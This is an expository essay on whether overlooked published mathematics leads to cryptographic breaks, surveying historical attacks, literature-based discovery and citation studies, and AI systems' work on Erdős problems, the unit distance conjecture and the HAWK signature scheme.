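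Koblitz proposed using **hyperelliptic curves** for cryptography in 1989. Their equations have a higher degree than those of elliptic curves, and he expected the discrete logarithm to be at least as hard on them because they are more complicated. Koblitz and colleagues later called this a "rookie mistake". On hyperelliptic curves, polynomials of low degree provide the small elements that elliptic curves lack, and in 1994 Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang used them for index calculus on curves of high degree.

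**Weil descent.** The 1994 attack soon threatened some elliptic curves too. In 1998 Gerhard Frey suggested moving the logarithm from an elliptic curve over a large field to a more complicated curve over a smaller one, where index calculus works. In *Constructive and Destructive Facets of Weil Descent on Elliptic Curves* (2002, submitted in January 2000), Gaudry, Hess and Smart did this for binary fields of composite degree. For fields of 2^(5ℓ) elements, with ℓ prime, the method reduces the work from about 2^(2.5ℓ) to 2^(2ℓ), or from 2^77.5 to 2^62 when ℓ = 31. In *Analysis of the Weil Descent Attack of Gaudry, Hess and Smart* (2000), Menezes and Qu examined fields of prime degree, where the attack does not seem to reach curves of practical size. The geometric construction dates from the 1950s, but Gaudry and colleagues also relied on what they called recent advances in hyperelliptic logarithms.

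**RSA with a mostly known message.** Suppose a sender uses public exponent 3 and an eavesdropper knows all of the message except one part, such as a password. The unknown part x is a root of a cubic polynomial modulo N. Coppersmith's method uses lattice reduction to combine multiples of that polynomial into one with very small coefficients. The new polynomial's value at x is too small to be a non-zero multiple of the modulus, so it must be zero, and ordinary algebra finds x. A lattice built from the original polynomial alone works if x has fewer than about a sixth as many bits as N. In 1996, Coppersmith raised that limit to about a third by also including powers of the polynomial.

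**Short generators.** In several systems proposed from 2010 onwards, the private key is a short element g of a cyclotomic ring, which consists of whole-number combinations of powers of a root of 1. The public key describes the set of all multiples of g. *Recovering Short Generators of Principal Ideals in Cyclotomic Rings* (Cramer, Ducas and colleagues, 2015) divides the attack into finding any element h with the same multiples, and then getting from h to g. The two differ by a unit, an element whose reciprocal is also in the ring. After taking logarithms, the units form a lattice, and cyclotomic units, which number theorists have studied since the nineteenth century, provide a good basis for it. Rounding to a nearby lattice point removes the unit and leaves g. Daniel Bernstein sketched an attack in 2014, as did Campbell, Groves and Shepherd. Cramer, Ducas and colleagues analysed the rounding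 step in March 2015. Finding h needed either a quantum computer or a 2014 algorithm by Jean-François Biasse and Claus Fieker, so the attack came at most a year after the newest result it relied on.

**The strong Diffie–Hellman problem.** Some pairing-based systems assume that an attacker who sees g raised to many successive powers of a secret x learns nothing useful. At Eurocrypt 2006 Jung Hee Cheon showed that in some groups of order n, these values let an attacker find x in about n^(1/3) operations instead of n^(1/2). For a 160-bit n, that is about 2^53 operations instead of 2^80. Daniel Brown and Robert Gallant had described the same method in 2004 for another purpose.

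Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues announced in August 2004 that they had found collisions in the hash function MD5, meaning different messages that produce the same output. They built on differential cryptanalysis, a technique from about 1990 that studies how a difference between two inputs spreads through a calculation. But they also needed a new way of adjusting the messages so that the difference followed a planned path.

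**Small-characteristic fields.** Some pairing-based systems used extensions of the fields with two or three elements. In 2013 Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Antoine Joux and Emmanuel Thomé found a way to compute discrete logarithms in these extensions in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial time. They used index calculus, which was some ninety years old, but their method of breaking large elements into smaller ones was new and built on work Joux had published a few months before.

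Ward Beullens's 2022 attack on the **Rainbow** signature scheme recovered a key for its lowest security level in about 53 hours on a laptop. The attack was new, but its simplest version starts with the differential of the public key, a linear map obtained by comparing the key's values at nearby inputs. Fouque, Granboulan and Stern had used the same map in 2005 to break Matsumoto–Imai again and to attack a randomised variant of it. Beullens saw that about one random guess in sixteen would make this map vanish somewhere on the secret part of the key, and that known methods for solving quadratic equations could then find where. Rainbow also dates from 2005, so the gap between the older result and the break was arguably seventeen years.

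The table gives two figures for some of these cases, because the attack's new step could count either as an ingredient, which makes the wait zero, or as part of making the connection.

| Target | Attack | Main older ingredients | Age in years | Waiting time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves of low embedding degree, 1985 | Menezes and colleagues, 1991 | Weil pairing, 1940; Miller's algorithm, 1986 | 51; 5 | 3 to 5 |
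| High-degree hyperelliptic curves, 1989 | Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang, 1994 | index calculus, 1920s | about 70 | 5 |
| Matsumoto–Imai, 1988 | Patarin, 1995 | linear algebra, 19th century | over 100 | 7 |
| RSA with exponent 3 and a mostly known message, 1977 | Coppersmith, 1996 | lattice reduction (LLL), 1982 | 14 | 0 or 14 |
| Trace-one curves, 1992 | Smart; Semaev; Satoh and Araki, 1997–98 | p-adic elliptic logarithm, in a textbook by 1986 | at least 11 | 5 (11 from the textbook) |
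| Curves over binary fields of composite degree, 1985 | Gaudry and colleagues, 2000 | Weil's construction, 1950s; hyperelliptic index calculus, 1994 | over 40; 6 | 0 or 6 |
| MD5, 1992 | Wang and colleagues, 2004 | differential cryptanalysis, about 1990 | 14 | 0 or 12 |
| Strong Diffie–Hellman problem, 2004 | Cheon, 2006 | Brown and Gallant's method, 2004 | 2 | under 2 |
| Pairing systems over small-characteristic fields, 2001 | Barbulescu and colleagues, 2013 | index calculus, 1920s; Joux's method, 2013 | about 90; under 1 | under 1 |
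| Short-generator systems, 2010 | Cramer and colleagues and others, 2014–15 | cyclotomic units, 19th century; Biasse and Fieker's algorithm, 2014 | over 150; 1 | 1 or less |
| Rainbow, 2005 | Beullens, 2022 | differential of the public key, 2005 | 17 | 0 or 17 |

### The missing denominator

Many of the ages in the table are large, but that is weak evidence of an overhang, because nearly every attack and nearly every system that people attack uses old results. RSA, for example, relies on a theorem Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. To learn anything from the ages in the table, one would have to compare them with the ages of results used in ordinary cryptographic papers, and the difference might be small.

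The waiting times are more informative, but the table includes only cases that succeeded. Estimating how often old mathematics breaks a system would also require knowing how often people have tried an old theorem and failed. Nobody keeps that count, because most failed attempts are never published. Martindale and Panny's 2019 list of failed attacks on SIDH is a rare exception.

Attacks on elliptic curves provide another partial record. In September 1998, within a year of Smart's submission, Silverman circulated a plan for attacking all elliptic curves over prime fields. Like Smart's attack, it extended the points, but to the rational numbers instead of the p-adic numbers. The attacker would take up to nine combinations of P and Q, find a curve with rational coefficients that passes through the extensions of all of them, and hope for a relation between these new points that revealed x. Silverman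 named the method xedni calculus, "index" spelled backwards, because it reversed the steps of index calculus.

At first nobody could tell whether the plan worked. Koblitz and colleagues describe the worry among supporters of elliptic curves, who were then competing commercially with RSA. Analysis then showed that the plan would be extremely slow because the rational curve has too few small points, which is much the same reason Miller had given in 1985. In 2007 Silverman analysed four possible attacks based on extending points to the rational numbers or similar fields, and explained why each fails.

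Of the published attempts to break curves by this kind of extension, one worked, on a rare family of curves, and at least four failed. The true success rate must be lower, because this count leaves out unpublished attempts. Silverman wrote the textbook that Smart and Semaev used, and even he could not tell at the outset whether his own plan would succeed. It can take months of expert work to find out whether a promising connection leads to an attack.

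### A stricter test

A better test of whether a break was waiting in the literature is whether every ingredient was public for at least five years while the target was under active study. Five years allows for the time people normally need to read, try and publish. Active study means that other researchers were publishing attacks on the target or analyses of its security. Without that condition, a break of a scheme that everybody had ignored would count as evidence that connections are hard to see.

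SIKE clearly passes, because researchers wrote a steady series of papers on its published points over eleven years. Researchers also attacked Rainbow repeatedly after 2005, and it was a finalist in NIST's competition, so it passes if Beullens's use of the differential counts as a connection rather than a new technique. Wiener's attack on short RSA exponents passes if the target is RSA in general, but may not if the target is the later proposal to use short exponents.

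Trace-one curves are so close to the five-year limit that moving the chosen dates by a few months would decide whether they qualify. The pairing attack is also close, but it fails if the algorithm had to be public and not just in circulation. Matsumoto–Imai and the hyperelliptic curves meet the limit, but it is doubtful that enough people were studying them. Coppersmith's attack and the MD5 collisions meet it only if we ignore the new techniques they needed, which seems wrong in both cases. The knapsack system and the remaining breaks do not qualify.

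Of the fourteen breaks, one clearly passes and perhaps three more arguably do. We can't estimate a rate from this count because the fourteen are not a random sample. A fairer count would start from a list of targets fixed in advance, such as the 69 schemes that NIST accepted into the first round of its post-quantum competition in 2017, and date the results that each break of those schemes used. That would remove the bias towards famous attacks, though it would still miss the theorems that people tried without success.

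## Do useful results lie unread in other fields, and do AI systems find them?

Cryptography has too few dated breaks to show how much usable knowledge goes unnoticed, but people in other fields have looked for it. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that published papers support useful conclusions that nobody has drawn, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". If some papers report that A affects B, and others report that B affects C, then A may affect C, but only someone who reads both groups will notice.

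### Fish oil, magnesium and Swanson's method

In Raynaud's syndrome, the blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten too much in the cold. Swanson compared 25 articles on how dietary fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. One link was blood viscosity (B). Fish oil (A) can reduce it, and doctors had reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's (C). Swanson was apparently the first to propose in print that fish oil might help them.

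Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, look for two groups of papers whose claims link up in this way but which have no contact with each other. That means neither group cites the other, and no third paper cites both. Someone may still have thought of the connection privately, but there is no sign of it in print. They wrote a program, ARROWSMITH, to help with the search:

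1. The user picks a disease or other problem, C, and a possible partner, A, either from the program's suggestions or from a hunch.
2. A search of the medical database MEDLINE, which then held 8 million records, collects the titles that mention A and the titles that mention C.
3. The program lists every word that occurs in both sets of titles, leaving out about 5,000 words too common to be useful.
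4. The user reads the titles linked by each remaining word and decides whether any of them form a real chain from A to C.

Swanson and Smalheiser did not expect to automate the last step soon, because it takes an expert to tell a meaningful link from a shared word. The method would probably have struggled to find the link that broke SIKE. Kani's title shares only two useful words, "elliptic" and "curve", with the title of Jao and De Feo's first SIDH paper, *Towards Quantum-Resistant Cryptosystems from Supersingular Elliptic Curve Isogenies*, and those words would also have linked Kani's paper to thousands of others.

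In 1988, Swanson gave a second example, connecting magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven separate links. One is that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that crosses the brain's cortex and may play a part in migraine attacks.

Doctors tested both ideas. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or an olive oil placebo. In a letter about the trial, Swanson quoted its conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". For migraine, Swanson and Smalheiser counted more than twelve research groups that had found either low magnesium in patients or improvement with magnesium supplements.

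This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The fish-oil trial was small, and the researchers already had a physiological reason to expect a benefit, so they might have run it without Swanson. Swanson and Smalheiser made the migraine count themselves, and finding low magnesium in patients does not show that taking more of it helps. They reported seven examples in ten years but did not say how many promising links led nowhere. Even when both links in a chain are sound, A may have no useful effect on C, so each idea needs a trial. In mathematics a proposed connection is easier to test, because other people can check the proof.

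### Papers that sleep for years

Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, used citation records to search about 20 million articles published since 1980 for ones that received few citations for years and then suddenly many. He measured how long the quiet period lasted (five to ten years), how rarely the article was cited during it (at most one citation a year counted as "deep sleep") and how many citations it received in the four years afterward.

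Such articles are rare. Of about a million articles published in 1988, 48 slept deeply for ten years and then received more than 20 citations in the next four. Van Raan fitted a formula to his counts:

N ∝ s^(−2.7) · c_s^(2.5) · c_w^(−6.6),

where N is the number of such articles, s the length of the sleep, c_s the citations during it and c_w the citations after it. Doubling the number of citations required after waking makes the articles about a hundred times rarer.

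These counts depend on where van Raan set his thresholds. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, avoided thresholds and covered 22 million papers from more than a century of the natural and social sciences. They plot a paper's citations year by year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. The beauty coefficient B adds up how far the paper falls below that line:

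B = sum over the years t up to the peak of (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t)),

where c(t) is the number of citations in year t and ℓ(t) is the height of the line. If nobody cites a paper for ten years and ten papers then cite it in year ten, its peak, the line rises by one each year and B is 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45. If its citations had risen steadily along the line, B would be 0. The fifteen highest scores in the study are all above 2,000.

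Ke and colleagues also found that the top sleeping beauties became important in disciplines other than their own. Co-author Filippo Radicchi told ZME Science that for about 80 percent of them, at least three-quarters of the citations were interdisciplinary. This fits Swanson's view that specialists overlook useful work in other fields.

*Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) comes closer to measuring connections, because it counts pairs of papers that authors began to cite together only after a long delay. It found 1,196 such pairs, mostly in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, followed by physics, computer science, chemistry and engineering. Mathematics is not among the leading fields, but mathematicians publish far fewer papers than biologists, so this is weak evidence of how often they overlook a connection.

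Late citation does not prove that anyone could have used a paper sooner. A paper's sleep is counted from publication, so it can include years when nobody could have used the result. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes physics papers that lay dormant until experimental techniques improved. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, points out that if citation is partly random, some papers will seem to wake up just by chance.

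Van Raan's most extreme case shows another problem. Larry Romans published a paper on supergravity in 1986 that nobody else cited for ten years, after which it received 64 citations in four. Joseph Polchinski, a string theorist, was the first to cite it, but he had rediscovered the phenomenon without relying on Romans's paper, which a colleague remembered afterwards.

### Finding, joining and inventing

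Mathematics offers cleaner evidence, because it has public lists of unsolved problems and a proof either works or does not. An AI system that has read much of the literature might help in three ways:

- **finding a forgotten answer**, where a published paper already solves the problem but the people interested in it do not know;
- **joining known tools**, where nobody has solved the problem but a combination of published results would;
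- **inventing a tool**, where the solution needs a method that does not exist yet, as LLL did not before 1982.

Finding forgotten answers does little to help an attacker, because cryptographers usually notice published attacks on systems they care about. Among the breaks described earlier, the method that Brown and Gallant published in 2004 and Cheon used two years later comes closest to being an exception. People broke SIKE by combining known tools, and an AI system would have to do the same to break a cryptographic system with old mathematics.

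### Ten answers already in print

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. By the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open". But "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, as The Decoder explained.

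That October, Mark Sellke of OpenAI posted that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten problems listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had "all been open for decades". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted his post.

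A month later, OpenAI gave a more careful account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). In it, Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney list ten problems for which GPT-5 found a published solution and ten more for which it found notable partial progress in the literature. They also mention that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved.

GPT-5 had therefore found forgotten answers, which Weil had described as new mathematics. This embarrassed OpenAI, but ten published solutions that the site's visitors had missed are good evidence that forgotten answers exist and that a language model can find them.

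### Gemini and 700 open problems

In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind used Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the company's Gemini model, to try all 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers passed each stage of checking.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own checks | 212 |
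| Answers that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Mathematically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Already in the literature | 9 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Some of these versions came from mistakes on the website or in Erdős's own papers, but most came from Aletheia misreading a technical term.

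In five of the nine old cases, Aletheia identified the published solution. In the other four it worked out an answer, and people later found an older one. The team found no sign of copying in Aletheia's reasoning logs, but it could not rule out that the model had absorbed the argument during training, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". It is therefore not always clear whether Aletheia found an answer or worked one out.

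The number of apparently new solutions was once nine. An earlier version of the study reported five, the figure in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), and the February revision reported four. The count fell because people found older solutions and sorted out what was already known, not because anyone found an error in a proof. Four is therefore an upper limit, and Feng and colleagues find it plausible that someone solved those problems years ago too.

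Some of the older answers were in unlikely places:

- a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089 in passing, and its authors seem not to have realised that Erdős had asked the question;
- Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- Erdős himself had settled Problem 333 in a 1977 paper;
- Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

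Early on Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, then a student at Cambridge, announced that he and Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 to solve Problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed to the 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The pair had more success on 4 January with Problem 728, for which nobody found an earlier solution. But Barreto, who also co-wrote the Gemini study, stresses that the proof closely follows earlier work, which that study traces to the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

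Most of the new solutions from this period required only a short step to combine known tools. Aletheia's answer to Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The team's experts judged that none of its four new answers would make a research paper, and "the right expert" could easily have found nearly all of them. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the Erdős problems solved that January as low-hanging fruit.

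### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is much less obscure. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about it. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's conjectured answer.

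A row of n points gives n − 1 pairs at unit distance, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and the two numbers in each sum can be swapped or made negative, most points in a large grid have 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into unit distances, which gives about 8n pairs.

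65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another such prime doubles the number of neighbours, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1105 gives 32. But the grid must be wide enough to fit these longer distances, so the number of useful primes grows very slowly with n. Erdős's method gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, and this exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best upper bound, from 1984, was about n^(4/3).

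OpenAI's model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1, for a fixed δ above 0 and infinitely many n. Sawin (2026) showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that δ can be 0.014.

The points of Erdős's grid are the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The new construction replaces them with the integers of a larger number field, a system made by adding the roots of some polynomial to the fractions. In the fields needed here, the integers form a lattice with f complex coordinates, and keeping only one coordinate puts the lattice points in the plane. If a lattice vector has absolute value 1 in every coordinate, any two lattice points that differ by this vector land distance 1 apart in the plane.

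The aim is therefore a lattice with many of these unit vectors that is not too sparse. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shortened version of the model's proof, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a sequence of number fields in which f grows without limit but the lattices do not become too sparse. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964 shows that such sequences exist.
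2. Choose the fields so that a fixed prime, such as 101, splits completely in all of them. In the Gaussian integers, 101 = (10 + i)(10 − i). In the larger fields it splits into f such pairs of factors (strictly speaking, prime ideals).
3. Fix a whole number k. Each pair offers k + 1 ways to divide k factors between its two members, so there are (k + 1)^f combinations in all. Sort them into h classes, where h is a number that depends on the field. Some class must contain at least (k + 1)^f / h combinations, and comparing these with one another gives at least that many unit vectors.
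4. For these fields h is at most r^(2f), where r is fixed, so there are at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f unit vectors. Choose k large enough to outweigh the other losses.

The number of points is then at most X^f, and the number of unit distances is at least Y^f/2, where Y is larger than X. As f grows, the exponent relating unit distances to points stays above 1 by nearly the fixed amount log Y/log X − 1. In the worked example by Alon and colleagues, k has 18 digits and the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10^(−38). That is enough to disprove the conjecture, although Sawin's value is far better.

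### Did the model invent a tool?

Nearly all the parts were old. In 2007 Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh sorted products of split primes into classes in a similar way to study a different question about number fields. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built sequences of fields in which infinitely many primes split. Hendrik Lenstra, whose integer programming method Shamir used against the knapsack system, had used the same kind of sequence to make error-correcting codes. OpenAI describes the number theory as "well-known to algebraic number theorists", though its use in plane geometry was a surprise.

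The new step was to let the number of coordinates grow while the primes stayed fixed. In the reflections that Alon and colleagues collected, Will Sawin explains why people had missed it. The natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to pick one larger field and take more and more of its integers, but this gives the same bound as the grid whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "very scary" because such attempts are hard to control and often fail.

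Most people had not looked for a counterexample because Erdős believed the conjecture was true. Bloom says a mathematician would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith in number fields, and enough knowledge of class field theory. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who wrote the reflections could have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a reason to before the model's proof appeared.

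Tim Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. A rough version of the measure is 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert needs. One hint here is "Look for a counterexample", which is only one bit but valuable because so few people expected it to help. Another, which Sawin proposed, is to let the fields grow but keep the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list would be short. He expects Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof for the related distinct distances problem would need a much longer one, because it brought several unexpected ideas into geometry. He admits this is speculation.

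The unit distance result therefore seems to combine known tools from unusually distant areas of mathematics. Arul Shankar rates it higher, as a sign that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". The step to growing fields was ingenious, but number theorists already made similar moves in other problems. Once they had seen this one, they could write out the whole argument in a few pages.

The formula used for cryptographic breaks gives a waiting time of 62 years if the newest ingredient is Golod and Shafarevich's theorem, or 19 years if it is Ellenberg and Venkatesh's argument. Both are longer than the eleven years for SIKE. Mathematicians worked on the problem constantly during that time, although much of their effort went into trying to prove a false statement. Soon afterwards, four mathematicians including Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture,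 on sums and products of real numbers.

### Clearing the neglected problems

The mathematician Terence Tao said after the October 2025 episode that models like GPT-5 were most useful for speeding up basic research tasks such as searching the literature. He started a public wiki to record what AI tools had contributed to the Erdős problems. Within months it listed about 100 problems that the tools had helped move from open to solved, mostly through literature search. Bloom's site had recorded 111 such changes in the twenty months before September 2025, and some of those were also rediscoveries of old proofs.

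Daniel Litt, another contributor to the reflections, points out that people choose a few problems and think about them deeply, whereas the best AI results have come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. He calls this "a vast expansion of the attention aimed at mathematical problems". Most of the Erdős problems had received little attention, so even a modest success rate solves many of them. In May 2026 a second DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them.

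These success rates are still low, and published results can make them look higher. Wood warns that the unit distance proof does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. The Gemini study is unusually informative because it reported its failures, partly on Tao's advice. Of the 200 answers that its mathematicians could grade, 137 were wrong, even though they had passed Aletheia's own checks. The slowest part of the work was checking whether the correct answers had already been published.

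Erdős problems may also suit AI systems better than most mathematics does. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done well, and many are short and easy to state.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) test AI systems on Erdős problems that remain open after the easy ones have been solved. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Each system has a budget of 300 dollars per problem and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, solved two of the 68 problems (3 percent). It might have solved more with a larger budget or if ordinary written proofs had been allowed.

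## Have AI systems turned known tools into new attacks?

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme in NIST's post-quantum competition. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. The attack combines published tools, although most of the important ones were only one to three years old.

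### HAWK and the lattice isomorphism problem

A digital signature lets anyone with the public key check that the owner of the private key approved a message. The HAWK signature scheme uses the simplest lattice, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, and describes that grid in a way that hides the coordinates.

In the plane, suppose the key's owner picks the secret basis vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1), which between them generate every whole-number point. The owner publishes only their dot products: 5 for the first with itself, 3 for the first with the second, and 2 for the second with itself. Anyone can then work out the squared length of x copies of the first vector plus y copies of the second, which is

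5x² + 6xy + 2y²,

but not the direction in which either vector points. To undo the disguise, an attacker looks for perpendicular combinations of length 1. Here (x, y) = (1, −1) and (1, −2) will do, and they give a basis that works as well as the secret one.

This is a case of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the rotation that turns one given lattice into another. The problem is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes meant for real use, uses a lattice with 1,024 dimensions.

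As Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, describes it, the signer hashes the message to a point h that lies between lattice points, converts h to the secret coordinates, picks a nearby grid point, and converts that point back. The verifier uses the public dot products to check that the result is close to h. With the toy key, h = (1/2, 1/2) becomes (1.5, 1) in the secret coordinates. The nearby grid point (1, 1) converts back to (0, 1). Computed with the public dot products, its squared distance from h is 5/4 − 6/4 + 2/4 = 1/4. A forger who rounded h down to (0, 0) would be at a squared distance of 13/4.

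HAWK uses a structured lattice to keep its keys small. The secret basis is a two-by-two matrix B with determinant 1, whose entries are polynomials in a symbol ζ, where ζ^n = −1. Each polynomial has n integer coefficients, so the lattice has 2n dimensions. The public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is B with its rows and columns swapped and every ζ replaced by 1/ζ.

HAWK is fast, needs only whole-number arithmetic, and has signatures of 555 bytes. In May 2026 it was the only lattice-based scheme in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*. NIST asked for more analysis of HAWK's version of the isomorphism problem, but noted that the techniques cryptanalysts had used on related versions "currently appear inapplicable" to it.

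### A symmetry hidden in the key

Until July 2026, the best way to recover a HAWK key was BKZ, a stronger relative of LLL that repeatedly finds the shortest vectors in blocks of the basis. The computation required grows exponentially with the block size, and recovering a HAWK-512 key required blocks of 452 dimensions.

In 2023 Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, proved that an attacker can recover a disguised d-dimensional grid by solving shortest-vector problems in dimension d/2 + 1. For HAWK-512 that dimension is 513, which is worse for the attacker than 452. *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) showed that an attacker who knew one extra automorphism of the lattice could halve the dimension of the problem.

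An automorphism is a symmetry that maps the lattice onto itself without changing any lengths. The ordinary grid has many, such as swapping two coordinates or changing the sign of one. An attacker usually can't apply them, because the key hides the coordinates. Some symmetries of HAWK's lattice are public, such as multiplication by ζ, but van Gent and Pulles needed another, and no one knew whether an attacker could find one.

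Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, answer that question. They start from the map that replaces ζ by −ζ, which they call τ. It changes the sign of every odd power of ζ, so in the secret coordinates it is a symmetry of the grid. To apply it to a point x in the public coordinates, one converts x to the secret coordinates, changes the signs and converts back. This takes x to V·τ(x), where

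V = B⁻¹τ(B).

An attacker who knows V therefore has the extra automorphism. V depends on the secret key, but it also satisfies two equations that the attacker can write down:

1. τ(V) is the inverse of V, because changing the signs turns B⁻¹τ(B) into τ(B)⁻¹B. V has determinant 1, so its inverse is just V with the two diagonal entries swapped and the signs of the other two changed.
2. QV equals B\*τ(B). This matrix stays the same if one applies τ, swaps rows and columns, and replaces ζ by 1/ζ.

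So the attack combines two well-known symmetries of these polynomials, ζ → −ζ and ζ → 1/ζ. Both equations are linear in the coefficients of V, and the only other thing in them is the public key. For a key far simpler than any real one, the matrices are

```
B = | 1   ζ |     Q = |  1    ζ |     V = | 1  −2ζ |
    | 0   1 |         | 1/ζ   2 |         | 0    1 |
```

Changing the sign of ζ in V puts 2ζ in the corner, and the resulting matrix is the inverse of V, as the first equation requires. The product QV has rows (1, −ζ) and (1/ζ, 0), and the three operations in the second equation leave it unchanged.

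V has 4n unknown coefficients, but the whole-number solutions of the two equations form a lattice of only n dimensions. With a suitable measure of length, V is one of the shortest vectors in this lattice. Straznickas and Weis prove that the lattice is, up to scale, a disguised grid with spacing 1 in n/2 + 1 directions and √2 in the other n/2 − 1. An extension of Ducas's method finds the lattice's n + 2 shortest vectors by solving shortest-vector problems in at most n/2 + 1 dimensions.

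The attacker can then identify V by checking which coefficients are even. Changing a number's sign doesn't affect whether it is odd or even, so B and τ(B) agree modulo 2, and subtracting the identity matrix from V leaves only even coefficients. Of the n + 2 candidates, only V and −V pass this test.

The attacker uses V to compute the lattice points that the automorphism fixes. In the secret coordinates, these are the points with only even powers of ζ. They form an ordinary grid in n dimensions instead of 2n, and Ducas's original method recovers this grid, again by solving problems in at most n/2 + 1 dimensions. The grid's shortest vectors give a working private key.

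### What the attack saves

The figures in the table are from the paper. The third column gives the estimated number of operations for a single shortest-vector search in β dimensions, 2^(0.292β). The last column gives a more detailed count of logic gates per search, multiplied by the number of searches. The new attack needs at most about 2^22 searches for HAWK-512 and 2^24 for HAWK-1024.

| Size | Dimension of each search | Cost of one search | Cost of the whole attack |
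|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 → 129 | 2^62 → 2^38 | no total given |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^150 → 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^274 → 2^150 | 2^288 → 2^182 |

According to Anthropic's announcement, the work needed to attack HAWK-256 fell from 2^64 to 2^38. The lower figure does not measure all the computation needed to recover a key. A 96-core server can do 2^38 simple operations in seconds, but the recovery took a few hours on such a machine. HAWK-256 is a practice size that its designers published as a challenge for cryptanalysts.

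The attack is still far from practical against the larger sizes. Anthropic says it cuts HAWK's key strength in half, which describes the dimension better than the proven cost, since 108 is well over half of 150. But Straznickas and Weis count far more searches than an attacker would probably need. Using the less cautious method of HAWK's designers, they estimate a cost of 2^80.8 for HAWK-512 and 2^146.5 for HAWK-1024, close to the halving Anthropic describes.

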